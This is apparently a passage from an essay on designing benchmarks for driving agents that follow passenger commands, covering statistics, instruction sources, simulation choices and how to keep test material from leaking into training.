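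Confidence intervals should reflect the same grouping. The usual method is to repeatedly draw whole routes or pairs at random, with replacement, and recompute the result each time, keeping each route's wordings, opposed requests and seeds together. Martinez-Sanchez and Greer similarly drew from 135 passenger instructions instead of the 5,012 moments at which they tested the models. Treating each moment as independent would have made the results look far more certain than they were. If the commands come from many speakers, the draw should also keep each speaker's commands together.

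Comparing 23 variants with the canonical one at the 5% level would produce about one false alarm on average even if wording had no effect. Researchers could avoid most of these false alarms by choosing a few main comparisons in advance, such as long versus short commands and commands with versus without each qualifier.

### Templates, language models or people?

Template instructions take little effort to write, and anyone can reproduce them, but they vary little. Language2Drive's 384 instructions contain only 216 different sentences because some tasks share wordings.

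Language models produce more varied instructions, though some are unnatural. One LIBERO-Plus rewrite turns a plate into "the flat surface used for holding food", which nobody would say in a real command. It also replaces the front of the stove with the area for adjusting the heat, which may not be the same place. An agent could therefore fail on this instruction even if it understood it as well as a person would.

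Commands from real people avoid this problem but won't fill a grid evenly, since few passengers will say "In 200 metres, make a turn." The grid also leaves out much of what passengers say, including pointing words, corrections and conditions.

A benchmark could therefore have two parts. The first would be the grid, which could be used to find out why an agent fails. A language model would edit real commands to fill the gaps in the grid, and people would check that each variant sounds natural and that its label matches what it permits. Ribeiro and colleagues divided the work similarly, with a language model suggesting words for a template and a person filtering them. The second part would contain unedited passenger commands, with their audio and timing, to test whether the agent fails in practice.

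### Real passengers and real roads

A scripted passenger makes the comparison fair by giving every agent the same answers at the same moment. Real passengers interrupt, change their minds and adapt to what the car seems to understand, but testing with them is slow and expensive, and no two agents would get the same conversation. The main test should probably use scripts, with a smaller study in which people direct the best agents in a driving simulator. If the agents rank differently in that study, the scripts are leaving out something important.

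An extended benchmark could use simulated or recorded roads. In the CARLA simulator, the car can carry out each of two opposed requests, and the software has data on every lane and exit. But the images are synthetic, and an agent trained on real roads may fail for that reason alone.

Scenes reconstructed from recordings look more realistic, but the recordings are short. You et al. found 308 possible route choices in theirs and had to drop 94 because there was too little footage before the instruction and 29 because there was too little after it. In the 30 tasks they kept, the car had between 5.3 and 12.1 seconds to act. The recorded passenger typically gave more notice than that, so these scenes can't test whether an agent remembers a normal request long enough to act on it. Benchmarks should run the full grid in CARLA and could use reconstructed scenes to check a few short manoeuvres with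 realistic images.

### Preventing agents from learning the test

Once a benchmark's wordings are public, developers can train on them, deliberately or not. *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (2023) studied this with language models. Training on examples from a behavioural test suite greatly improved scores on the phenomena those examples covered, which made the models look better than they were. It also hurt general performance, but adding ordinary task data reduced that damage and improved scores on phenomena left out of the training. Training on varied commands can therefore be useful, but scores on the kinds of variation seen in training will overstate an agent's ability.

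Benchmarks need to hold back whole categories of command, not just individual sentences, because a new sentence from the same template closely resembles the published ones. *Checking HateCheck* (2022) held back whole categories of test for hate-speech detectors and treated a fall in performance on them as a sign of overfitting. A driving benchmark could publish examples of long and vague commands but keep private all commands in which speakers correct themselves, then switch the hidden category in the next edition.

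Scenes and speakers also need to be kept separate between development and test tasks. You et al. already keep all the wordings of a pair on the same side of this split, and they checked that named places and road layouts don't appear on both sides. All of a passenger's spoken commands should stay on one side too.

In LIBERO-Plus, Fei and colleagues trained a model on more than 20,000 new examples made with the same automated methods as the test. Its score rose by 37.2 points on altered camera views and by 4.8 points on rewritten instructions. The training instructions were new, but a language model had rewritten them in the same way as the test instructions, so the 4.8-point gain doesn't show how the trained model would handle commands that people phrase themselves.
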